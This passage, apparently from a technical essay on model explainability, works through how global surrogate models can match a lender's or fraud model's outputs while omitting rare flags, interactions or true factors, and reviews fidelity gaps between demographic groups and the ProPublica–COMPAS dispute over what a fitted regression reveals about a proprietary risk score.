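The flag counts for somewhat more here than in the ranking by average contribution, because variance squares the effects and so gives large ones more weight, but frequency still matters most. If only one applicant in a thousand had a flag, its share would fall to about 1%, even though every flagged applicant would still be refused.

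These shares determine how much fidelity a surrogate loses by leaving terms out. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An Approximation Theoretic Perspective of Sobol' Indices with Dependent Variables*, proved that the total share of all terms containing a factor equals the relative squared error of the best possible approximation without that factor. This error is $1-R^2$, so the best surrogate without the fraud flag has an R-squared of 1 − 0.088, or about 0.91. Similarly, if the factors are independent, the best surrogate that keeps every factor but leaves out the interactions has an R-squared of 1 minus the interactions' combined share.

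The result describes the best surrogate, and a cruder one does worse. An analyst could simply delete the flag from the lender's formula, which amounts to treating every applicant as unflagged. The mean squared error would then be 400 instead of 396. The best surrogate lowers the constant by 2 points to allow for the flag's average effect:

$$g=598+100\,I-80\,D$$

### The lender's surrogate on 10,000 applicants

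The surrogate can produce only four scores, one for each combination of income and debt.

| Income | Debt | Original score without a flag | Original score with a flag | Surrogate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 700 | 500 | 698 |
| High | High | 620 | 420 | 618 |
| Low | Low | 600 | 400 | 598 |
| Low | High | 520 | 320 | 518 |

Suppose 10,000 people apply, in exactly the stated proportions. Of the 9,900 without a flag, the original model refuses the quarter with low income and high debt, or 2,475 people. It also refuses all 100 flagged applicants, for a total of 2,575 refusals. The surrogate refuses the 2,500 people with low income and high debt, flagged or not.

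The two models make the same decision for every unflagged applicant and for the 25 flagged ones who also have low income and high debt, which is 9,925 decisions, or 99.25%. A rule that approves everyone would match only 74.25%. Checking only refusals would not make the problem obvious either, because the surrogate reproduces 2,500 of the 2,575 refusals, or 97.1%, with an F1 score of 0.985. But it gets 75 of the 100 flagged applicants wrong, and its formula cannot show that the flag was a reason for the other 25 refusals.

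A decision tree would probably omit the flag too. A tree with three leaves can reproduce the surrogate's decisions: approve if income is high, and otherwise refuse if debt is high and approve if it is low. Asking about the flag first adds a fourth leaf and raises agreement to 100%. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the total of disagreement and penalty is 0.0075 + 0.03 = 0.0375 for the smaller tree and 0 + 0.04 = 0.04 for the larger one, so the analyst's own criterion favors the tree without the flag. The larger tree has the lower total only if the penalty per leaf is below 0.0075. In both cases the criterion works as designed, trading a small average loss of agreement for a shorter tree, but it doesn't take into account who bears that loss.

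### How far the overall score limits individual errors

The surrogate's residual is +2 points for each unflagged applicant and −198 for each flagged one. Its mean squared error is therefore 0.99 × 2² + 0.01 × 198² = 396, which is the variance of the missing term.

A known mean squared error (MSE) does limit how many large errors there can be. If more than 3.96% of cases were off by 100 points or more, those cases alone would push the average above 0.0396 × 100² = 396. In general, for any error size $t$,

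$$\text{share of cases with}\;|f(x)-g(x)|\ge t\;\;\le\;\;\frac{\text{MSE}}{t^2}=\frac{(1-R^2)\,\text{Var}(f)}{t^2}$$

So at most 4% of the lender's applicants can have scores that are off by 100 points or more. This bound requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed. Like any fidelity figure, it holds only for the population on which the analyst measured it.

The bound does not show which cases have large errors. An R-squared of 0.91 is equally consistent with a surrogate that misses everyone by about 20 points, since 20² is close to 396. The actual surrogate is nearly perfect for 99% of people and off by 198 points for the rest. That is close to the worst the bound permits, because it allows errors of 198 points or more in at most 1.01% of cases. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, an overall mean squared error of 396 allows an error of 199 points for every member. The guarantee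 is therefore useful to someone responsible for the whole loan book, but it puts almost no practical limit on the errors within a small group.

### When the factors are correlated

The variance split assumes that the factors are independent, which they rarely are in real records. Hart and Gremaud show the problem with the model $f=x_1+x_2$, where both factors have a variance of 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. The usual formulas give each factor a share of $(1+\rho)/2$ and their interaction a share of $-\rho$. With a correlation of 0.8, the shares are 90%, 90% and −80%. They still add up to 100%, but a negative share of variance makes no sense, and the formulas give a large interaction for a model that only adds two numbers. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) likewise states that, with dependent inputs, a Sobol' index can no longer be read as a percentage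 of variance explained.

Statisticians have only partly repaired the decomposition. In the generalised version, a pair term contains nothing that either of its two factors could explain alone, but the single-factor terms of different factors may overlap. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit form of this decomposition for continuous inputs within fixed limits. A companion paper, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026), gives a closed formula for categorical inputs that works under any pattern of dependence. However, when some combinations of values never occur, several decompositions can fit the same model, and Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues prefer the simplest. Two analysts who choose different decompositions could then report different effects for the same factor.

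The loss in R-squared from omitting a factor is still well defined when factors are dependent, because Hart and Gremaud proved their result for that case too. In their example with a correlation of 0.8, the best surrogate without $x_1$ or without $x_2$ loses 10% of the R-squared, while a surrogate that omits both loses all of it. An analyst who tests factors one at a time could conclude that both are dispensable, because each can substitute for the other.

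### Interactions

An interaction can hide a factor that affects every case. Suppose an online shop's fraud model sends an order for checking when either the payment card or the delivery address is foreign, but not both. Logicians call this rule an exclusive-or.

If half of the cards and half of the addresses are foreign, and the two are independent, the model sends half of all orders for checking. The share is also half among orders with a foreign card and among those with a domestic card. The card's average effect is therefore zero, and so is the address's, which makes both single-factor terms zero and leaves the pair term to account for 100% of the variance. Yet changing either the card or the address between domestic and foreign reverses the output for every order.

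The best additive surrogate for this model gives each order a score of 0.5 and mentions neither factor. Larger versions of the puzzle exist. For yes-or-no inputs that are independent and evenly split, Ferrere and colleagues note that the terms of the decomposition are multiples of parity functions,

$$\chi_A(x)=(-1)^{\sum_{i\in A}x_i}$$

which equal +1 when an even number of the factors in the set $A$ are present and −1 when the number is odd. The shop's rule is $\tfrac12-\tfrac12\chi_{\{1,2\}}$. A rule based on the parity of three factors would leave no trace in any single factor or any pair, so an analyst who searched every pair would find nothing.

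With an even split, the surrogate's R-squared is zero, so the fidelity score at least reveals the problem. The danger is greater when the split is uneven. Suppose only 10% of cards and 10% of addresses are foreign, and the two are still independent. Both are domestic in 81% of orders, exactly one is foreign in 18%, and both are foreign in 1%. A foreign card now makes a check likely, because the address is usually domestic, so the single-factor terms are no longer zero. The best additive surrogate gives these three kinds of order scores of 0.02, 0.82 and 1.62, respectively. Its R-squared is 0.78, and if it sends orders scoring above 0.5 for checking, it agrees with the original model on 99% of orders.

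All of the disagreements are orders in which both the card and the address are foreign. The original model lets all of them through, but the surrogate gives them the highest suspicion score, so a customer abroad who pays with a foreign card and wants delivery to their home there would look like the clearest case for a check. The fraud model's rule is the same as before, and the change in the mix of orders alone made a useless surrogate look excellent.

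Interactions in real models are usually less extreme. In the mortality model of *Explainable AI for Trees*, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raises the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. An additive surrogate has a single curve for blood pressure, so it would understate the effect for the young and overstate it for the old. When opposing groups are of similar size, the surrogate may fit an average case that doesn't exist, which *Context-Adaptive Inference* calls a "phantom population". For example, if a score rises by 100 points with income for half of the applicants and falls by 100 for the other half, an additive surrogate without an interaction term shows no effect of income.

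Interactions among many factors may be a minor problem in practice. Ferrere and colleagues report that single-factor and pair terms are often enough to reconstruct a model's output. This is encouraging for surrogates that include pair terms, but an average reconstruction error, like R-squared, can look good even when a few cases are badly wrong. Surrogates that allow for interactions may also miss the right ones. In a simulation based on an exclusive-or, Mairhöfer and colleagues found that RuleFit, which combines rules with a linear formula, reproduced the forest's predictions best but had low structural similarity to the forest, meaning that it relied on different factors.

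### Fidelity gaps between social groups

The people for whom a surrogate fails may share something broader than a rare flag, such as a low income. Eshbaugh fitted a linear surrogate to a neural network that predicts Californian house prices. The fidelity score was about 0.65 on ordinary test data and nearly the same at the high end of the income range. It fell to 0.289 at the low end because the network's behaviour there was far from linear.

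Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such differences between groups defined by sex or race. Their four data sets covered the incomes of 48,842 adults, bar examination results of 20,427 law students, deaths among 21,139 intensive-care patients and reoffending among 6,150 defendants. They trained the original models (a neural network and a logistic regression) on half of each data set, fitted the explanation models on another 30%, tuned them on 10% and kept the last 10% for testing. None of the models received group membership as an input unless an experiment required it.

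Two of the explanation methods were global surrogates: a shallow decision tree and an additive formula called a generalised additive model (GAM). The table gives the results for the neural networks, in percentage points of agreement with the network. The "shortfall" is how far agreement for the worst-served group falls below the average over all cases, and the "gap" is the average difference in agreement between pairs of groups.

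| Data set | Groups | Shortfall, GAM | Shortfall, tree | Gap, GAM | Gap, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 (sex) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Bar examination | 5 (race) | 13.5 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Intensive care | 2 (sex) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 2 (race) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The 13.5-point shortfall comes from the law student data. On the other data sets, no global surrogate had a shortfall above 1.5 points, for either type of original model. The results show that large differences can occur, but give little reason to expect them everywhere. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Balagopalan and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) to test how well each surrogate ranked the cases that the original model classified as positive above the others. The largest gap between groups on this measure was 8.1 points, for a tree that imitated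 a logistic regression on the intensive care data. The same tree had a gap of only 1.2 points in simple agreement.

Local explanations also had gaps in fidelity. LIME, a method that fits a small linear surrogate around each case, had a shortfall of 21.4 points on the law students and a gap of 20.6 points between men and women in the income data. SHAP, which assigns each factor a contribution to one output, had no gaps when it used all of the factors, because its contributions add up to the original output by construction. When the researchers limited both methods to fewer factors, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. Using fewer factors could also widen the global trees' gaps, though less regularly. Omitting factors to shorten an explanation can therefore reduce its fidelity more for some groups than for others.

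A gap of this kind also makes a surrogate unreliable evidence of fair treatment. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the disparity in positive-decision rates between two groups in the surrogate differs from the disparity in the original model by exactly the difference between the groups' average residuals. For the invented lender, suppose that all 100 flagged applicants belong to a minority of 500 people, and that income and debt are distributed the same way in both groups. The original model refuses 200 of the 500, or 40%, compared with 25% of everyone else. The surrogate refuses 25% of both groups. Its overall fidelity is still 99.25%, but its fidelity within the minority is 85%. A regulator who examined only the surrogate would see no disparity.

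Fitting the trees on a balanced sample did not consistently shrink the gaps. The researchers repeated records from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size, but the gap grew substantially for the tree that imitated the logistic regression in intensive care. Balancing may have helped so little partly because the worst-served group was not always the smallest. Training the original network to treat the groups more equally worked better by one measure. For the law students, the tree's gap in agreement fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but its AUROC gap was still 7.0 points.

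Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for the causes using simulated data, so that they could vary one condition at a time. They generated 20,000 cases in two groups, trained neural networks and logistic regressions, and explained the predictions with LIME. The gap was at most 1.6 points when they reduced one group to 5% of the training data or withheld a relevant factor from the model. It reached up to 4.5 points when they left part of one group's range out of the training data. By far the largest gap, 27.6 points, occurred with a neural network when the same factor affected the outcome differently in the two groups.

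That last condition is an interaction between group membership and another factor. It had little effect on the logistic regressions, whose gaps stayed below one point, presumably because a linear model can't represent much of the difference and so leaves little for a linear explanation to miss. In real income data, with equal numbers of men and women in training, Mhasawade and colleagues found gaps of 4.6 to 7.8 points. Their experiments concern local surrogates, so the figures don't carry over to global ones, but a single formula for the whole population is at least as poor at representing a factor whose effect differs by group.

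*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) extends the question to text. It compares explanations of language models' outputs for pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". It considers faithfulness to the model, robustness, and complexity, which matters because a more complicated explanation is harder for the person concerned to understand. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in their survey of this research, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that even explanations that treat groups equally would not be enough, because people in each group must also be equally able to understand an explanation and act on it.

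The existence of fidelity gaps is more certain than how much harm they cause. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model's predictions of who will pass the bar, along with explanations of varying fidelity. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences between men and women in how often the officer decided correctly. The researchers estimated that these gaps alone would cause over 200 wrong decisions in a typical year, when 60,000 or more people apply to American law schools. The estimate relies on assumptions about human behaviour taken from studies of a different task, and the researchers say it needs testing with real decision-makers.

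## Surrogates that match the outputs but use other factors

A surrogate can also rely on factors that the original model never uses, if they are correlated with the factors it does use. For example, if most people who miss payments also have overdrawn accounts, a surrogate that uses only overdrafts can reproduce nearly all the decisions of a model that uses only missed payments.

### How one factor stands in for another

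Suppose a lender's model refuses every applicant who missed a payment in the past year and accepts everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 missed a payment, and 190 of them have an overdrawn account. Among the 800 who paid on time, 10 have an overdrawn account. A surrogate that refuses everyone with an overdrawn account agrees with the lender's model on 190 refusals and 790 acceptances, so its fidelity is 98%. Yet an overdraft is the wrong explanation for all 190 shared refusals, because the lender's model uses only missed payments. If one of these applicants cleared her overdraft, the surrogate would accept her but the lender's model would still refuse her.

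For models that output scores, a formula gives the fidelity that a stand-in can reach. Let the original model's score be $f=x_1$, let the surrogate have access only to $x_2$, and let both factors have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. The best linear surrogate and its R-squared are

$$g(x)=\rho\,x_2,\qquad R^2=\rho^2$$

A correlation of 0.95 therefore gives an R-squared of about 0.90. Several weak stand-ins can also combine to give a high R-squared. Five factors that are uncorrelated with one another, but each have a correlation of 0.4 with $x_1$, give 5 × 0.16 = 0.80. An analyst who looks only for a single strong correlation would miss them.

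An analyst who had data on both factors would not make the overdraft mistake, because missed payments reproduce the lender's decisions perfectly and the fitting procedure would select them. Surrogates use stand-ins when the analyst's data lack the factor that the original model uses, which is a common problem for outside auditors, or when the surrogate has to be short.

To see the effect of a size limit, suppose instead that the lender refuses applicants who either missed a payment or have high debts. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 missed a payment and a different 100 have high debts. Ninety people in each group have overdrawn accounts, as do 20 of the other 800 applicants. A surrogate limited to one question agrees with the lender on 90% of applicants if the question is about missed payments, and also 90% if it is about debts. If the question is about overdrafts, agreement rises to 96%, because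 most of the refused applicants are overdrawn and few of the others are.

CART would choose the overdraft question even with all three factors available, because the average Gini impurity is about 0.075 after that question and 0.178 after either of the others. Since CART picks its questions one at a time, a larger tree would still begin with overdrafts, and readers expect the first question to use the most important factor.

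Testing the surrogate on more real applicants reveals little, because the same correlation holds among them. The analyst can detect that the surrogate uses a different factor by running both models on invented records without that correlation. In the two-factor example, 20% of applicants missed a payment and 20% have an overdrawn account. If the analyst draws the two factors independently, the overdraft surrogate agrees with the lender's model on only 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of records, while a rule that accepts everyone agrees on 80%. Independent sampling produces some impossible records and is a poor way to fit a surrogate, but it suits this test because it removes the correlation. The analyst needs permission to run the original model on invented records.

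### Structural similarity

Structural similarity is the extent to which a surrogate uses the same factors as the original model, regardless of its outputs. The overdraft surrogate has a fidelity of 98% but no structural similarity. Mairhöfer and colleagues measured structural similarity for random forests as a distance between the factors in a surrogate's questions, rules or formula and the factors on which the forest's trees split. A distance of zero means that both use the same factors.

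The measure does not capture how a model uses its factors. One of the paper's simulations had only two factors, and ten methods had a distance of zero because they used both, yet they differed in how well they matched the forest's predictions. A surrogate could even treat high income as a risk where the forest treats it as a strength, and the distance would not change.

Measuring structural similarity also requires access to the original model's internals. A bank can count the factors in its own forest's trees, but an outside auditor without that access has to infer them from the model's responses.

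### Twelve methods compared on random forests

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 methods by using each to explain forests of 500 trees. They used 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, and 67 public benchmark data sets. In the simulations, they knew which factors produced the outcome, so they could count how many of these each surrogate used and how many irrelevant ones it added.

Nine of the methods learned only from the forest's predictions, and nothing in the fitting rewards using the forest's factors. The other three worked from the forest's trees instead. MRT ("most representative tree") selects the forest's most typical tree and presents it unchanged. ART ("artificial representative tree") builds a new, short tree by adding whichever question brings it closest to the forest's structure. inTrees extracts rules from the trees, then simplifies them and selects a subset.

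The methods that best reproduced the forest's predictions were often not the best at matching the factors it used. SLIM, a short tree with a separate formula in each leaf, matched the predictions most closely on 23 of the 28 benchmark data sets with numerical outcomes. MRT had the highest structural similarity on the benchmarks, but its predictions were comparatively far from the forest's on the numerical data sets. In simulations where each factor had a simple additive effect, a plain linear formula was among the best at reproducing the forest's predictions but had low structural similarity.

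The exclusive-or simulation mentioned earlier also shows that a surrogate can match a forest's predictions without matching its structure. Each record had 20 yes-or-no factors, only two of which determined the outcome. RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best, despite its low structural similarity, but was only slightly ahead of ART and inTrees, which both used the two relevant factors and no others. Someone who chose a surrogate by fidelity alone would have picked RuleFit and got a less faithful account of the forest.

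In this simulation, a model could also give the correct outcome every time without using either of the two true factors, by counting how many of the other 18 are present. Every record has exactly ten of the 20 factors, so that count is nine when exactly one true factor is present and eight or ten otherwise. No single factor among the 18 carries any information about the outcome. A short surrogate cannot express such a count, but the example shows that checking factors one by one does not rule out a combination of them standing in for the true ones.

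Another simulation had two subgroups. One factor determined which subgroup a record belonged to, three mattered only in one subgroup, and three others mattered only in the other. ART and RuleFit used four of these seven factors (57.1%) and no irrelevant ones. At least two of the three missing factors must have been specific to a subgroup. A reader who saw only the factors these models used could not tell that any were missing. Node harvest, which combines many overlapping rules, used six of the seven but needed a much larger model.

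In the simulation with exponential effects, eight of 100 factors influenced the outcome. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of factors.

| Method | Form of the surrogate | True factors used (of 8) | Irrelevant factors used (of 92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | One weight for each selected factor | 8 | 22 |
| MRT | One of the forest's own trees | 8 | 92 |
| Node harvest | Weighted average of overlapping rules | 7 | 0 |
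| SIRUS | Weighted sum of frequently recurring rules | 6 | 0 |
| RuleFit | Rules combined with linear terms | 5 | 0 |

The linear formula used every true factor and 23.9% of the irrelevant ones. Of its roughly 30 terms, 22 were irrelevant to the outcome, and a reader would have had no way to tell which.

These counts compare the surrogates with the process that generated the data, not with the forest. MRT is one of the forest's trees, so the forest must have split on all 92 irrelevant factors, and a surrogate that lists some of them may be describing the forest correctly. RuleFit's short list describes the data more cleanly, but a developer who wants to know whether the forest has learned chance patterns in the training data would learn more from MRT, despite its hundreds of questions.

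Mairhöfer and colleagues used recommended or default settings throughout their comparison, and they say tuning the methods to each data set could change the rankings. The available software for half of the methods could handle only numerical outcomes. Some runs also failed. Node harvest produced results for only 13 of the 28 numerical data sets, and ART and RuleFit each exceeded a 24-hour limit on two. The comparison covered only random forests, so the rankings may not hold for neural networks or other models.

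The design also reveals little about rare but decisive factors. In most of the trees, every leaf had to contain at least 10% of the training records, and in the benchmark data the researchers merged any category that covered less than 20% of records into an "other" group. A fraud flag that applies to 1% of applicants could hardly appear in such a test.

### ProPublica's regression on the COMPAS score

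A long dispute about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) centres on factors that stand in for others they correlate with. COMPAS is a proprietary score from 1 to 10 that American courts and jails use to estimate whether a person will commit another offence. Its questionnaire has 137 items. *Official Response to Science Advances*, a statement by the developer, equivant (formerly Northpointe), says that most of these items assess people's needs and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. The developer does not publish the weights. Race is not among the questions, as ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the 2016 article that started the dispute, acknowledges.

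ProPublica, a news organisation, obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the statistical work. Among other tests, it fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 defendants. The formula estimates the probability that a defendant's score is medium or high (5 or more) instead of low:

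$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $z$ is a constant of −1.526 plus a coefficient for each characteristic that applies. This is a global surrogate in all but name. The table gives its main coefficients.

| Characteristic | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Younger than 25 (compared with 25 to 45) | +1.308 |
| Older than 45 (compared with 25 to 45) | −1.356 |
| Black (compared with white) | +0.477 |
| Female | +0.221 |
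| Each prior offence | +0.269 |
| Current charge is a misdemeanour | −0.311 |
| Reoffended within the next two years | +0.686 |

ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher score, after adjusting for the other characteristics. The formula gives that figure for a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend, but not for every defendant in the data. His probability of a medium or high score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is black, which is 45% higher. With five prior offences, the probabilities are 45.5% and 57.4%, which is 26% higher.

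The last row of the table shows why we can't tell from the coefficients which factors COMPAS uses. COMPAS computes its score before anyone knows whether the defendant will reoffend, so the score cannot have used that fact. Yet reoffending has a larger coefficient than race. This is probably because people who go on to reoffend differ from others in ways that the questionnaire records and ProPublica's data do not, so reoffending serves as a proxy for the missing answers. ProPublica included it to compare people with similar later records, which is a defensible aim. But the coefficient for race could also reflect missing information.

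### The reconstruction by Rudin, Wang and Coker

The best-known criticism of the regression concerns age. ProPublica's method page lists three age bands, so the formula's output changes with age at only two points. The 2018 version of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker) wrongly objected that ProPublica had assumed a linear relationship between age and the score, although its own appendix reprints the bands. The published version (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) corrected the description and objects instead that three broad bands approximate the effect of age poorly, particularly for young people.

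Rudin and colleagues tried to isolate the part of the COMPAS formula that depends on age. They began with the developer's guide for practitioners, which gives the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum. A higher current age and a higher age at first arrest lower the score. Higher values on the subscales for history of violence, education and work, and past noncompliance raise it. A person with the lowest possible value on every subscale, whose first arrest was at their current age, should therefore have the lowest score possible for someone that old. If the data contain such a person at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows the effect of age alone.

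According to the guide's formula, that edge should be a straight line. In the data it bends. For the general score, Rudin and colleagues fitted three connected segments to 100 people near the edge:

$$f_{\text{age}}(a)=\begin{cases}-0.056\,a-0.181 & a\le 33.27\\ -0.033\,a-0.961 & 33.27<a<49.82\\ -0.021\,a-1.534 & a\ge 49.82\end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is age in years and the result is in raw-score points, which the developer converts to the 1-to-10 scale. (The 2018 version gives the middle slope as −0.032.) Each additional year lowers the score by 0.056 points for people in their twenties and by 0.021 points for people over 50. The curve for the violence score is much steeper at the start, at 0.205 points a year up to about age 22.

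The bend matters for the coefficient on race because black defendants in Broward County were younger than white defendants, with median ages at assessment of 27 and 33 in the 2018 version. ProPublica's formula treats these two ages as equal because both fall in its middle band, but the reconstructed curve puts them 0.34 raw points apart. A formula that ignores this difference can attribute part of it to race, since race carries information about age that the bands discard. Rudin and colleagues argue that race could appear significant for this reason even if COMPAS used neither race nor any proxy for it other than age and criminal history. They did not calculate how much of ProPublica's coefficient on race the age bands explain.

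In their own test for race, they first subtracted the age curve from each score. They then trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder from the available criminal-history items, once with race as an input and once without. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical error in raw points.

| Prediction model | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
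|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly once age and criminal history are taken into account. That conclusion is fair because the differences were small, but adding race reduced the error in all eight comparisons, by between 1.7% and 3.2%. The results therefore do not support a claim that race adds no further information about the score.

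They also leave much of the score unexplained. The researchers lacked the answers to the 12 questions on education and work and the 10 on substance abuse. They reasoned that these answers are highly correlated with race, so race should have improved the predictions noticeably if the questions had a large influence. The strength of this argument depends on a correlation that they could not measure in their data.

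Two other research groups had fitted formulas to the same scores, one linear and one additive. Rudin and colleagues objected that both relied on ProPublica's limited set of factors. If age is correlated with unrecorded survey answers, such a formula's age term will stand in for them and misrepresent how COMPAS treats age. The approach Rudin and colleagues used avoids this problem if the assumptions about the lower edge are correct. It has a smaller version of the problem, though, because most people on the edge have a current age equal to their age at first arrest, so the edge alone cannot show which of the two ages produces the curve.

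### The developer's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the developer in 2020. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer their main points in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza argued that the critics had mistaken a "clearly informal description" in the practitioners' guide for a complete technical account, and that explaining how the developer transforms its variables was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues responded that any reader would take the equation printed in the guide literally. They also read the reply as a sign that COMPAS may transform age nonlinearly. The quoted passage is consistent with that reading but does not confirm it.

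Jackson and Mendoza also questioned a check on whether the age curve had captured the whole effect of age. Rudin and colleagues had compared predictions of the remainder with and without current age, and found almost no difference. But age at first arrest was an input both times, and because the two ages are correlated, it could have substituted for current age. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and could not extract one.

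The paper had reported that COMPAS seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history, which is surprising for a score that predicts crime. The developer also objected that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, a somewhat clearer lower edge appeared, and they wrote that cleaner records might make it possible to recover the effect of criminal history. Using charges instead of arrests had probably hidden part of that effect.

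The two sides also came closer to agreeing on the number of inputs. Rudin and colleagues accepted that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the 137 items. They reported that the developer described COMPAS as a logistic regression on a small set of transformed variables. If so, the score is a black box mainly because it is secret, and anyone with the formula could settle the questions about age and race by reading it. Rudin and colleagues acknowledged that their hypotheses cannot be verified without the formula, except by the score's designers.

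COMPAS is still in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 report, evaluates the tool's predictive accuracy and reliability at a jail in New Mexico.

### Using race and differing by race

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that scores differ by race with the claim that the model uses race to compute them. Anyone with the scores and the defendants' records can check the first claim, which is about the outputs. The second is about how the model works, and a formula fitted to the outputs cannot establish that, even when the formula predicts the scores well.

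ProPublica's comparison of errors describes the model's outputs. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. These figures do not come from the regression, so the criticism of its age bands does not affect them.

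Such differences can arise without any use of race. In their 2018 version, Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and for nobody else. Among people who were not arrested again, the rule wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white defendants, by about 10 percentage points. This is roughly half the gap that ProPublica found for COMPAS. Conversely, a model could use race directly and still give the two groups equal average scores, if the points it added for race happened to cancel a difference in age.

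A model could also fall between these cases by using factors closely tied to race. The COMPAS questionnaire asks how hard it is for the person, compared with others, to find a job that pays more than the minimum wage. Rudin and colleagues regard this question as a direct indicator of socioeconomic status. A score that relied heavily on such answers could produce racial differences without using race as an input. Neither ProPublica's regression nor the later reconstruction can show how much weight COMPAS gives these answers.

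*False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a reply to ProPublica by Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel in *Federal Probation*, concluded that ProPublica had failed to show that COMPAS itself is racially biased. That is a reasonable conclusion about what the regression proves. The difference in error rates remains, however, and people who agree about the score's formula can still disagree about whether a score with those error rates is fair.

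For each of their models of the score that included race, Rudin and colleagues found another without race that was almost equally accurate. They could not tell from agreement with the outputs which of the two was closer to the real formula. Someone with an interest in the result can therefore select a surrogate that leaves out a sensitive factor on which the original model relies.

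## Why a summary of the whole does not explain one decision

Suppose Ana and Ben, who both have a fraud flag, apply to the invented lender, which approves scores of 580 or more. Ana has a high income and low debt. The lender's formula gives her 500 points, so the lender refuses her. The surrogate, which has no term for the flag, gives her 698, which is enough for approval. Ben has a low income and high debt. The formula gives him 320 and the surrogate gives him 518, so both scores lead to refusal. A fidelity test would count Ana as an error and Ben as a success, but the surrogate also explains Ben's refusal poorly.

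### Three meanings of "why was I refused?"

Ben might be asking how much each factor contributed to his score, which changes would have altered the outcome, or which facts were enough to determine it. Vidal and Ferry give a similar list of questions that explanations try to answer. These questions can have different correct answers, even for the same decision.

Ben's score is 320, which is 288 points below the average of 608. His low income accounts for 50 points of the drop, his high debt for 40 and his flag for 198, more than two-thirds of the total. The surrogate has the same average score, but only income (−50) and debt (−40) contribute to its score for Ben, so income appears to matter most.

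These figures depend on using the average score as the reference. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) ask in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, "the contribution compared to what?" An analyst can't remove the salary from a loan application, only replace it with another valid salary. Ben's income contributes −100 points compared with a high-income applicant's, and nothing compared with another low-income applicant's. The surrogate omits the flag whichever reference the analyst chooses.

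A question about changes asks for a counterfactual. The analyst looks for the altered application $x'$ that is closest to the real one, $x$, among those that the model would approve:

$$\min_{x'}\;d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ge 580$$

Here $d$ can count the factors that differ. Ana needs one change, because removing the flag raises her score to 700. The table shows how different changes would affect Ben.

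| Change to Ben's application | Lender's formula | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 320, refuse | 518, refuse |
| High income | 420, refuse | 618, approve |
| Low debt | 400, refuse | 598, approve |
| No flag | 520, refuse | 518, refuse |
| High income and low debt | 500, refuse | 698, approve |
| High income and no flag | 620, approve | 618, approve |
| Low debt and no flag | 600, approve | 598, approve |

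The surrogate implies that Ben only has to lower his debt. If he spends two years paying it off and applies again, he will score 400 and the lender will still refuse him. No single change would help him, and every combination that would help includes removing the flag.

The remaining question is which facts were enough. A set of facts $S$ is sufficient for a decision if the model would decide the same way whatever the other factors were:

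$$\text{decision}(z)=\text{decision}(x)\quad\text{for every } z \text{ that shares the facts in } S \text{ with } x$$

The flag is sufficient for refusal, because the best possible score with a flag is 500. Low income and high debt are also sufficient together, because the best possible score with both is 520, but neither is sufficient alone. Ben therefore has two separate grounds for refusal and needs two changes to remove both.

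In the surrogate, only the combination of income and debt is sufficient. It is also sufficient in the lender's formula, but the surrogate alone isn't enough to establish that. In the earlier bank example, a missed payment is sufficient for the small tree to predict default, yet the forest predicts repayment for 15 of the 150 borrowers who missed one.

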